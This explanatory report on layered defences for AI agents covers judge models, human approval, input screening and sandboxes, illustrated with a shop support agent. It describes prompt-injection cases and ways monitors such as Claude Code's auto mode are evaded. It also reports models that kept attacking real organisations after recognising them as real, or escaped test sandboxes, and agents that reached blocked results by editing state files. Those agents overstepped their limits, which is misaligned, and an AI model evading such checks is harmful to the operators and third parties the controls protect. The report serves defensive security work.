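The drawbacks are that somebody has to write and maintain each tool, and the agent can't handle a task that nobody foresaw. If the shop keeps the general command tool for such tasks, the agent may also use it for deletions, and the narrow tool then protects very little. The shop could instead send unusual requests to a developer and use the old command logs to decide which tools to build next.

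Coding agents can't go as far, because running new code is a large part of their job. Their designers can still move common actions, such as fetching a page or editing a file, into separate tools with clear arguments, and confine whatever still runs in the shell.

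## Checking message text and file contents: second models and human approval

A narrow tool can make call F impossible but does little to prevent call E, in which the support agent emails the right customer but includes another customer's data. The checks described so far do worst on this kind of error. Most of the attacks that got past IntentFlow and Sapien were attacks on content or meaning.

### What data-loss filters catch

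A data-loss filter searches outgoing text for items with a recognisable form, such as card numbers, national identity numbers and access keys. Card numbers are among the easiest to detect because the last digit is a checksum of the others, which lets a filter discard nine in ten random numbers of the right length. Google Cloud lists masking personal and health data as a separate control that runs alongside its checks on tool calls.

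Pattern matching also works on code that an agent writes to a file. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of open-source guardrails that Meta uses in production. One of them, CodeShield, looks for known insecure patterns in eight programming languages. In the paper's example, an agent copies a way of building database queries from a popular web post. The post isn't an attack, but the code would let a stranger's input change the query. CodeShield rejects the code, and the agent rewrites it until it passes.

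If call E's body contains the other customer's card number, a filter will probably flag it. The other customer's name, address and purchases are much harder to detect, because a correct receipt contains the same kinds of information. The shop can improve on pattern matching by using its own records. Its gateway can extract every email address, phone number and order number from the body, look each one up, and deny the call if any belongs to someone other than the customer on order 1042.

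For receipts, the shop can also stop the model from writing the text. A `send_receipt` tool could take only an order number, fill in a template from the order record and send it to the address on that record. Call E then can't happen with a receipt unless the agent supplies the wrong order number, which a task policy can check for.

### Judge models and what they receive

The agent still has to write some messages itself, such as a reply to a complaint. The reply might contradict its source by promising a refund today when the payment service reported five working days. It might quote a colleague's note that the customer is probably lying. The note concerns the right customer and looks nothing like a secret, but the shop would not want her to read it. A reply can also be accurate and harmless but discuss a ticket unrelated to her question. No list of forbidden strings covers these cases,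 because whether a sentence is acceptable depends on the source, the reader and the task.

A judge model can assess all three, but designers disagree about how much information to give it. AlignmentCheck, another part of LlamaFirewall, uses a larger model to check the agent's written reasoning for signs that its goal has changed. Chennabasappa and colleagues call the tool experimental. In one of their scenarios, a travel-planning agent reads a poisoned review site and begins to summarize the user's chat history for an outsider. AlignmentCheck should detect that this is unrelated to planning a trip and stop the agent before it sends anything.

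*The Task Shield* (2024) describes a narrower check that extracts the instructions an agent is following and scores whether each one contributes to the user's goals. The paper tests the check on one benchmark with one family of models. It acknowledges that the check may work less well with weaker models and that an attacker who knows about it could adapt.

The narrowest design gives the judge two pieces of text and one question. Sapien uses this design to check whether an email faithfully summarizes a file. Google's semantic governance policies use the broadest design, which gives the judge the whole conversation. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which decides whether a call may run without a person's approval, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' output. The last column of the table is inferred from each design, not based on tests.

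| Check | What the judge receives | Question | Likely result for call E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's policies | Conversation, written rules and proposed calls | Does the call fit the request and the rules? | May catch it, if the history shows whose data it is |
| AlignmentCheck | The agent's reasoning | Has the goal changed? | Misses an honest mix-up, because the goal is the same |
| Task Shield | The user's goals and the agent's instructions | Does this step contribute? | Misses it, because sending a receipt does contribute |
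| Auto mode | User messages and tool calls | Did the user authorize this? | Can't tell whose data is in the body |
| Two-text question | The email body and order 1042 | Does the body contain personal details from outside this order? | Best placed to catch it |

The two-text question suits call E because somebody has already identified what could go wrong. A judge given the whole conversation can detect problems nobody predicted, but it has to process much more text and answer a vaguer question.

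### Google's semantic governance policies

*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Google product that was in preview in November 2026. A company writes its rules in plain English. When the agent's model proposes a call, Google's gateway intercepts the model's response and sends the call, the rules and the chat history to a judge model. The judge model checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with the rules. If either check fails, the gateway replaces the call with a denial message.

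Google's example is a finance team's agent that can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. Its only rule is that unreleased quarterly results may go only to addresses at the company until the earnings release, "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority". Pogorelec describes three calls:

1. The agent emails the results to the controller, and the judge allows it.
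2. The agent emails them to an outside investor, with a copy to a personal Gmail account. The judge denies this under the rule.
3. The agent reads a planning document in which hidden text tells it to delete the drafts in a folder of forecasts. The judge denies the deletion because the user did not ask for it.

Ordinary code could enforce a task policy that stops the third call and run a domain check that catches both outside addresses in the second. But code can't easily decide whether an email contains unreleased results, especially if the agent has paraphrased them. Without a judge, the company would have to forbid all outside email or let the results through.

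The judge is less suitable for exact limits. Google Cloud suggests rules such as a maximum refund of $80, which a Cedar policy can enforce with one comparison and the same result every time. In a sample log from Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, the judge uses 1,859 tokens to approve a refund, partly because the order number has an acceptable length, which a schema can also check.

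Google warns that the judge's verdicts may vary, so the same call could pass once and fail another time. It recommends starting with a dry run, in which the judge logs its verdicts without blocking anything. Google also notes that the judge relies on the conversation and the agent's instructions for its facts. If a rule depends on the date of the earnings release, somebody has to put that date in the instructions and keep it correct.

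The engine does not evaluate streamed responses, which a model sends piece by piece as it writes them. Many agents stream by default to seem faster, so a company's rules could go entirely unapplied. The same happens if the agent calls its model at a web path missing from the gateway's configuration. Google's setup example blocks traffic when the engine is unreachable, but that doesn't help if the gateway never contacts the engine. The executor should therefore refuse to run any call that lacks a recorded verdict.

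### Decision Gate: acting only on confident answers

*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a system that breaks the judge's task into small questions. Before deployment, a language model turns a company's policy into yes-or-no questions about the conversation and code that checks the records. For an airline, one question is whether the user asked to cancel a booking or only asked about cancelling. The airline policy produced 86 questions for six tools. The researchers dropped 17 of them because the judge objected to too many logged calls.

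The judge, Kev, doesn't write an explanation. It returns a probability for each answer, and JevAct counts the answer as "no" only if

P(yes) ≤ 0.05.

Anything less certain counts as "yes". The gateway flags the call if the code finds a violation or if the answers fail a logical rule that combines them. This threshold lets more bad calls through in order to block fewer good ones. On 260 labelled airline calls, the largest version of Kev caught 32 of the 101 bad calls and wrongly flagged 2 of the 159 good ones.

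A better judge would still miss some bad calls, because the questions covered only the airline's policy. Of the 101 bad calls, 42 broke none of the rules the questions covered but failed to do what the user wanted. The threshold also needs to be set separately for each model. At the same threshold of 0.05, a middle-sized Kev model caught 10 bad calls and the smallest caught none.

The code raised success more than the judge did. In a single run of the airline tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 50% without checks, 57.1% with the questions alone, 68% with the code alone and 72% with both. In a control that rejected every change once without examining it, success stayed at 50%, so GPT-4.1 benefited from being stopped at the right moments. For another agent model, gpt-oss-120b, rejecting every change once helped as much as the full system, which suggests that it mainly benefited from a second try.

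JevAct aids reliability, but it would need a change before it could protect payments, because after two rejections it runs the agent's next proposal without checking it. A gateway should deny or hold that third proposal.

However, the large Kev is cheap to run. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, it cost an estimated $0.0017 per task, compared with $0.0231 when GPT-4.1 was also the judge. Each check took 2.72 seconds on an A100 graphics processor, so 10,000 checks would cost about $15 at the paper's price of $2 an hour. The delay is harder to accept for a quick lookup than for a refund, but the system runs the judge only for calls that change something or end the agent's attempt.

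### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that takes over most approvals in the company's coding agent. Read-only calls and edits to files inside the project run without it. Other calls, including shell commands and calls to outside tools, go to the classifier unless a user's own rules already allow or block them. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks a call, a second stage reasons about the same material before making the final decision.

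The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's text so that it can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes tool results because injections arrive through them. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier was worse at detecting "overeager" actions, in which an agent pursues the user's goal by taking a dangerous step the user never authorized.

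| Stage | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number". It comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could be well above or below 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history.

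An independent test produced much worse figures. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests that were clear about the goal but vague about its scope or risk. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were file edits inside the project, which the classifier never received. The classifier missed 70.3% of the bad actions it did receive and blocked 31.9% of the good ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to the different workload and do not claim to contradict Anthropic. Their requests are more like "sort out this ticket" than an ordinary day's calls.

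When the usual command was unavailable, agents in the test often got the same effect by editing a state file directly, and these edits went unexamined. Anthropic exempts project files on the grounds that developers can review and reverse the edits later. That is reasonable for source code, but not for a file that a live system reads as soon as it changes.

Anthropic has since improved the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that attacks from Apollo Research, a safety company, got past it 12% of the time at first and 7% later. The classifier improved mainly because Anthropic gave it more facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. The shop could do the same for call E by having the gateway, not the agent, fetch the order record for the judge.

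The same report includes a prompt injection test by Trajectory Labs, in which none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode succeeded. But the average success rate against the latest Claude models without auto mode was only 0.09%, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to prevent.

### False alarms over 10,000 calls a day

A false-alarm rate of 0.4% sounds negligible. Suppose the shop's agents make 10,000 calls a day and 10 of them are bad. If *p* is the share of calls that are bad, *m* the share of bad calls the judge misses and *f* the share of good calls it flags, then the share of alarms that are real is

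p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f].

With Anthropic's figures, *p* is 0.001, *m* is 0.17 and *f* is 0.004. The judge flags about 8 of the 10 bad calls and 40 of the 9,990 good ones, so only about one alarm in six is real. Other published rates give these results:

| Judge | Bad calls caught, of 10 | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, both stages | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |
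| Auto mode, first stage only | 9.3 | 849 | 1.1% |
| Kev, largest version | 3.2 | 126 | 2.5% |

The rates come from coding and airline agents, so they only indicate the rough scale for a shop. Vague requests could easily cause most of the false alarms. If a tenth of the calls came from requests like those in Ji and colleagues' test, those calls alone would produce about 320 false alarms a day.

The amount of human work an alarm creates depends on whether it goes to a person or back to the agent. If a person spends two minutes on each, auto mode's 48 alarms take about an hour and a half a day, which is manageable for an organization of that size. The first stage alone would raise 858 alarms a day, which would take more than 28 hours to review. Anthropic avoids most of this work by returning the denial to the agent, which usually finds another way to continue. Claude Code involves a person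 only after three denials in a row or 20 in a session.

When the judge's verdicts vary, an agent may get a bad call approved by retrying it. If the call had an independent 17% chance of passing each time, the chance of it passing at least once in three tries would be 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. The true figure is probably lower because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes. Even so, for refunds and other payments, the gateway should store a denial and apply it to every repeat of the same call.

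### When the judge can be misled

The main objection to judge models is that they are language models like the agent, so text written by an attacker can influence them too. Anthropic deals with this by not showing the judge that text. This works for many dangerous commands, such as sending passwords to an unknown website, which is wrong whatever prompted it.

Removing tool results from what the judge sees doesn't work for checking content, because a judge cannot tell whether an email summarizes a customer's complaint faithfully without reading the complaint. Call E is easier because the order record is mostly trusted, but the body may still quote the ticket. Removing tool results also doesn't remove all untrusted text. In tests that *Ajar* (2026) describes, auto mode denied two wrong versions of a rent payment when the instruction to make the call was in the system prompt. When the researchers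 put the instruction in the user's input, auto mode allowed every call they presented. Auto mode is designed to treat the user's input as authorization, so text pasted into the request is as risky here as it was for ToolFence.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, doubts that any version of the classifier could stop one class of attack. In this attack, a third-party software package's instructions include a setup step that, when the agent runs it, runs another malicious package. The command looks like normal development work, and the classifier has not read the harmful code. Willison would like independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

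Defenders of judge models have two replies. Fixed rules can't read meaning at all, so the realistic alternative for a message body is often no check. And a misled judge does limited damage if it can only take permissions away. In such a gateway,

allow = fixed policy ∧ task policy ∧ judge.

If an attacker gets the judge to approve every call, the gateway is still as strong as it would be without a judge. The judge can also block the shop's legitimate calls by mistake.

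The second reply is sound for gateways that follow this formula. Google's policies fit it, since they cannot override a company's access controls. Auto mode fits it less well. Deny rules still apply, but the classifier allows calls that would otherwise have waited for a person, so a wrong decision can let the agent do something it could not have done without approval. ToolFence's judge can also grant new capabilities. The limit on damage also disappears in practice if the shop relaxes its $500 refund cap because it now has a judge.

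For the shop, this favours a judge that runs last, after the fixed checks, and answers one question about a few clearly marked pieces of text. The gateway should treat any answer other than "yes" or "no" as a denial.

### Human approval

A person can stop a call that a judge would pass, but only by examining it. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed.

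Testers also became less careful during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is good evidence of approval fatigue, the habit of clicking "approve" without reading. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because even early in a session the testers let through about five out of six dangerous commands. They were working on someone else's code with nothing of their own at risk, and a manager who approves payments from her own budget might well be more careful. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the product that did better.

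Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less directly. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, although most are presumably for safe commands. Among sessions that a safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

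Willison accepts that constant prompts do not produce safe behaviour, and notes that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The two positions are compatible if the gateway rarely asks for approval. Anthropic's figures suggest that asking rarely would help. The same users who approve 97% of single commands reject 39% of Claude's plans, which arrive less often and give them something to disagree with.

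The shop could therefore send a person only the calls that are hard to undo and that code can't settle:

- refunds above a set amount;
- the first message to an address that is not on the order;
- deletions that affect more than one file;
- messages that the judge flags as containing someone else's data.

Google's engine returns only "allow" or "deny", so a company that uses it would have to build this third option separately.

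The prompt's content matters as much as its timing. Any sensible employee will approve call E if the prompt describes it only as sending a receipt to the right customer. The reviewer needs to see the exact arguments, including the whole message body, taken from the call and not from the agent's description of it. She also needs to see the call's effects, such as the customer and charge behind an order number, the names of the files that a pattern matches, or the lines that an edit would change. For call E, the gateway could show the body beside order 1042 and highlight every name and number in the body that does not appear in the order. Her approval should cover only that exact call.

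A reviewer can sometimes see what a coding agent's command did and still reject it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests approval systems in a setup that rolls back a blocked command and returns the reason to the agent. A sent email can't be rolled back, so the reviewer has to see it before it goes out.

The shop can check how well its reviewers catch bad calls by occasionally inserting one that cannot execute and recording who approves it, as Anthropic did with its testers. If most reviewers approve it, the shop should send them fewer prompts or make the prompts clearer before it relies on their judgement.

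An unattended run that reaches a required approval waits until somebody opens the session and answers, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A refund requested overnight can wait until morning, but the order may have changed by then. The gateway should therefore let unanswered requests expire and show the reviewer the order's current state when the agent proposes the call again.

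## Combining parameter checks with input screening and sandboxing

Fixed rules, task policies, judge models and human reviewers all examine a call after the agent has proposed it. Input screening scans text before the model reads it, and a sandbox confines what an approved call does when it runs.

### What each layer has to go on

Input screening checks whether material looks hostile. The screen has the text and usually its source, such as a ticket or a web page, but not the action, because the model hasn't proposed one yet. The same sentence in a ticket may be harmless if the agent can only read orders but dangerous if it can issue refunds.

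Parameter checks test whether an action is authorized. The gateway has the exact arguments, the user's request and the shop's records. It cannot reliably judge what a paragraph means or what a script will do, and it has nothing to examine if the agent makes no call.

A sandbox limits what a program can reach. It controls access to real files, processes and connections, so it does not depend on predicting what the code will do, but it has no information about why the program is using them. It also covers only what runs inside it. A refund, for example, takes place on the payment company's servers, where the shop's sandbox has no effect.

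### Where each layer helps

The table covers calls B to F and three other cases. In the first, the agent tells the employee it has made a refund when it has made no call. In the second, a script passes review but behaves differently when it runs. The third is a repeat of the correct $48 refund, which is a permitted call that moves real money.

| Case | Input screening | Parameter checks | Sandbox |
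|---|---|---|---|
| B: $4,800 on order 1042 | Misses a mix-up of dollars and cents, because no text is hostile | Stop it, because the amount exceeds the limit and the request | Misses it, because the agent needs the payment service |
| C: $48 on another customer's order | Misses a mix-up between two search results | Stop it if a task policy names order 1042 | Misses it, because the connection is the same as for call A |
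| D: receipt to an address from the ticket | May catch an instruction in the ticket, but a bare address looks ordinary | Stop it, because the order has a different address | Misses it if the mail service is on the approved list |
| E: another customer's data in the email | Misses it, because both customers' records are genuine | Often miss it, because the recipient is correct | Misses it, unless the agent could never read the other record |
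| F: delete command covering every export | Misses a pattern that the agent itself made too broad | Stop it if the gateway works out which files match | Limits the damage if only one export is writable |
| False answer, no tool call | May catch an injection that caused it, but not the model's own mistake | Miss it, because there is no call to check | Misses it, because the answer reaches the employee by the normal route |
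| Script that changes behaviour when it runs | Misses it if the agent wrote the script | May miss it, because the text does not settle the effect | Limits which files and services the script can reach |
| Second $48 refund on order 1042 | Misses it, because nothing is hostile | Stop it if the gateway has recorded the first refund | Misses it, because the payment service is permitted |

Each "may catch" in the screening column applies only if an injection caused the bad call. The sandbox helps with calls that run code or touch files, but it does almost nothing about a wrong value sent to a service the agent needs.

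No layer reliably deals with the false answer. The harness can reduce the problem by taking the refund's status from the executor's log and showing it beside the agent's reply, so the employee doesn't have to rely on the agent's account. Call E still needs a content check or a narrow tool. Based on its sandbox entry, another remedy is to give the agent access to only one customer's records at a time.

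### What input screening can achieve

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, warns that it may never be possible to fully prevent prompt injection. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Prepared queries solved that problem, but language models have no equivalent because they only predict the next token from all the text so far. Training a model to prioritize its user, or marking the untrusted parts of a prompt, makes attacks harder but does not firmly separate instructions from data.

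David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", a reference to Hardy's compiler. Hardy's problem had a remedy, but for language models David C recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, mainly through safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. If a business cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable.

He is particularly wary of filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, similarly describes input controls as a partial mitigation, although it recommends injection filters.

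Measurements on current agents are harder to find than advice. *The Prompt Injection Problem*, by manveerc, cites Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reports the model's test results. With every safeguard on, automated attacks took over the model on the first attempt 8% of the time. That rate reflects both the model's training and its safeguards, so it doesn't show how much screening contributed. It also comes from a different test than the much lower Trajectory Labs rate for later Claude models, so the two rates don't establish a trend. Screens generally do worse against attackers who can study them and revise their text than against a fixed set of known attacks.

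Willison (2025) rejects the common argument that a defence which works 99% of the time is good enough. Prepared queries protect a database completely when developers use them correctly, and he sees no reason to expect less here. His objection holds where attackers can easily try many times. If each malicious ticket had an independent 1% chance of getting past the screen, an attacker who sent 100 would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The blocked tickets would still set off alarms, so the screen is worth having even though the shop can't depend on it. David C similarly recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries and the early failures may expose the attack.

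### Screening everything the model reads

Screening also has to cover every route into an agent's context, because one unscreened route is enough for an attack. AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP01 Multi-layer input validation and prompt injection defense* lists five: user messages, tool outputs, messages from other agents, retrieved content and the agent's memory. According to AWS, developers most often miss retrieved content, because they screen only what the user types. A developer who made this mistake with the support agent would scan the employee's request, which is the least likely source of an injection, but not the customer's ticket.

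AWS recommends that filters for prompt attacks block even low-confidence matches, because a successful attack could be serious. That may be too strict for a support desk. Customers ordinarily write things like "Please ignore my last message and use my new address", which resembles an injection. The desk can't refuse to read its customers' tickets, so it would be better to send a flagged ticket to an employee or let the agent read it with fewer permissions.

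David C relays a simple rule of the second kind from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. After reading the ticket, the support agent could do only what the customer could do, such as ask for a refund. This is safe, but the agent could not issue the refund itself. A task policy based on the employee's request avoids this problem because the authority for call A comes from the employee, not the ticket.

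The gateway can also catch some of what the input screen misses. If it denies call D because the recipient came from the ticket, the harness can quarantine that ticket before another agent reads it. AWS suggests an alarm for an unusual rate of failed parameter checks, which may indicate either an injection attempt or a badly configured tool.

### When the test environment was not sealed

Two disclosures in July 2026 showed that isolation can fail in different ways. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to three real organizations' systems during tests that should have had no internet connection.

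The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional system and find a hidden piece of information. An outside partner, Irregular, provided the environments. In the prompt, Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines did have access, and neither company knew. Anthropic later reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that had reached the real organizations.

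| Model | Outcome | Behaviour when the target appeared real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs against one organization, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data | Recognized that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used a security company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was still in a simulation |
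| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic is cautiously encouraged by the last row, since the newest model was the one that stopped. But it acknowledges that three incidents in different scenarios are not a controlled comparison.

Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the runs, and monitoring the logs during them, would have helped expose the problem sooner. The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic found it only in late July. The two organizations it had managed to contact by then had not detected anything, which suggests that relying on victims to notice incidents is a poor substitute for monitoring the runs themselves.

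Anthropic also thinks that a prompt with a clear list of permitted targets would probably have prevented the incidents. That may be right, and such a list is easy to write. But a prompt can't enforce the list, because a model may misread it or reason its way around it. Opus 4.7 continued in all four runs after recognizing that its target was real. Isolation did limit the consequences, because the tests ran on infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or customer data.

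Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. When it published its own assessment, it was arranging a review by METR, an independent evaluation organization. The distinction matters less for sandbox design, because the same behaviour would have reached nobody outside the test if the connection had been closed.

However, closing the connection is not always enough. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. The models then reached the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's environments, by contrast, had an open route that nobody had checked.

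Both companies were testing skilled models on tasks that required breaking into computers. A support agent has no such instructions, so these incidents are weak evidence of how often an ordinary agent would leave its sandbox. They are still a good reason to test the sandbox. Before each release, the shop can run a program inside it that tries to open a forbidden file and contact an unapproved address, and stop the release if either attempt succeeds.

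### Sandboxes and network limits for a working agent

The NCSC responded to the summer's incidents with a statement on 4 August, reported in the UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour*, and interim practical advice on 20 August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC advises organizations not to rely only on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework. Higher-risk agents should run in sandboxes that deny network connections by default, with approved lists or "service-aware" proxies for the connections they need. Each agent should have its own identity and short-lived credentials, and the organization should be able to halt it at once, if necessary by cutting its connection to the model.

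A service-aware proxy checks parameters at the edge of the sandbox. It interprets requests to a particular service, so it can distinguish accounts or operations that share a domain.

DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the NCSC also grades the isolation of the computer, from an agent running alongside other workloads with no isolation to one with dedicated hardware. The NCSC warns that agents may find weaknesses in these controls, and recommends several layers of isolation with regular checks of their configuration.

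For the support agent, the most useful arrangement is a sandbox whose only way out is the gateway, so the agent's code can't contact the payment service, the mail service or a cloud provider directly. This meets Anderson's requirement that nothing can bypass the monitor, and it would have stopped the command that deleted the production database.

The harness can restrict the file system just as narrowly. If a script has to process the export for order 1042, the harness can copy only that file into the sandbox. Call F would then match a single file. The agent must not control the sandbox's settings or the records of what it did. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise isolating agents in environments where they cannot write to the logs.

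### When two layers fail together

Suppose the screen misses 10% of attacks and the gateway also misses 10%. It is tempting to multiply the rates and conclude that only 1% get past both, but the correct formula is

P(both miss) = P(screen misses) × P(gateway misses, given that the screen missed).

Suppose the screen and the gateway each miss 10% of attacks when tested alone. Out of 1,000 attacks, the screen misses 100. If the gateway's errors are independent of the screen's, the gateway misses 10 of those 100, and the joint miss rate is 1%. If the gateway misses half of them, 50 attacks succeed. If both layers miss exactly the same attacks, all 100 succeed. Separate tests can't distinguish these three cases, because each layer's own miss rate is 10% in all of them.

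If the same language model screens the ticket and later judges the call, wording that misleads it once may mislead it again. Using a different model for each step should help, although models with similar training may still make similar mistakes. Code that compares order numbers doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't interpret the ticket.

A shared label can be worse because it may make two checks fail at once. If the whole order record is labelled "trusted", including the customer's delivery note, the input screen skips the record and the provenance check accepts an email address found in the note. Call D then goes through even though both layers worked as designed.

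The Anthropic incidents had a similar structure. The company ran its models without the usual misuse classifiers and monitoring to measure their full capabilities, which it says is safe only if the test is properly contained. The models attacked real systems partly because the prompt had told them they had no internet access. The false belief that the test was cut off from the internet therefore undermined both the decision to remove safeguards and the models' judgement. Anthropic also believes that the security company's scanner was compromised because it treated packages from a public registry as safe to install.

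Layers can also fail in sequence. The Australian guidance describes a hypothetical support agent with a scheduling component from another company. An attacker compromises the component, and the agent continues to use permissions that it checked only at startup. Because the agent's environment is poorly separated from those of other agents, the attacker then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions on every call would have interrupted the first part of this attack, and separating the environments would have interrupted its spread to the other agents.

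One way to avoid shared failures is to put the fallback in a different part of the system. In *MCP-DPT*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) sort attacks on MCP by the earliest layer that could prevent them and the layer that should contain them if that one fails. They divide an MCP system into six layers, from the model to the registry that distributes tools. Existing defences cluster around the tools, with larger gaps in the host application, the network and the supply chain. An organisation with two products that inspect tool descriptions might be better protected if it replaced one with a network limit. The classification is based on who controls each layer, not on measured success rates, so it can suggest where to put a fallback but not how often both layers will fail.

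To estimate how many attacks would get past both layers, the shop has to run the same attacks against each layer with the other switched off, then count those that pass both. The test set should also include errors that no attacker caused, such as a refund in the wrong currency unit. Otherwise, the test will overstate the value of the input screen.

### What to deploy first

None of these publications gives a single numbered sequence, but their advice fits together in this order:

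1. **Decide whether the task needs an agent.** The Australian guidance suggests considering simpler solutions first, and says that organizations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.
2. **Work out what could go wrong.** The NCSC's August advice is to examine the agent's prompts, tools, networks and services before choosing further controls.
3. **Build the boundaries.** The Australian guidance lists strong authentication, minimum permissions, expiring credentials and a sandboxed environment as prerequisites for introducing agents.
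4. **Limit the actions.** The gateway checks permission on every call, and a person approves those with serious or irreversible effects.
5. **Screen the inputs.** Screening comes after the limits on actions because David C puts more weight on limits that don't depend on a model.
6. **Expand gradually.** The agent gets more access as tests and monitoring justify it, and loses some after a failure.

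Taken literally, the first step would rule out an agent that issues refunds. A shop that wants one could start with an agent that only drafts refunds for an employee to issue, and later let it issue small refunds itself.

The Australian guidance acknowledges that this approach will reduce efficiency, and tells organizations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency gains. It gives no figures for the delay. The tests described in earlier sections suggest that fixed checks take milliseconds, judge models take seconds, and a task policy written from scratch can take minutes. Input screening adds a further delay each time the agent reads something, because it has to finish before the model gets the text.

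Wrongly blocked tasks add up in a similar way. If a task involves reading 20 pieces of text and the screen wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones, it will interrupt about one task in ten. Adding layers increases the total, so three layers that each wrongly stop 2% of good tasks, independently of one another, will together stop nearly 6%. A sandbox that denies connections by default will also break a legitimate task whenever a supplier moves to a new network address, until somebody updates the list of allowed addresses.

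AWS warns that false alarms lead teams to weaken their filters or turn them off. It recommends logging what the filter blocks and retuning it every month or quarter with samples of real traffic. If the shop still has to loosen something to keep its support desk running, the input screen is the safest control to loosen. A hostile ticket that gets past the screen still has to produce a call that the gateway will allow, whereas a looser refund limit or an open network route removes protection against mistakes as well as attacks.
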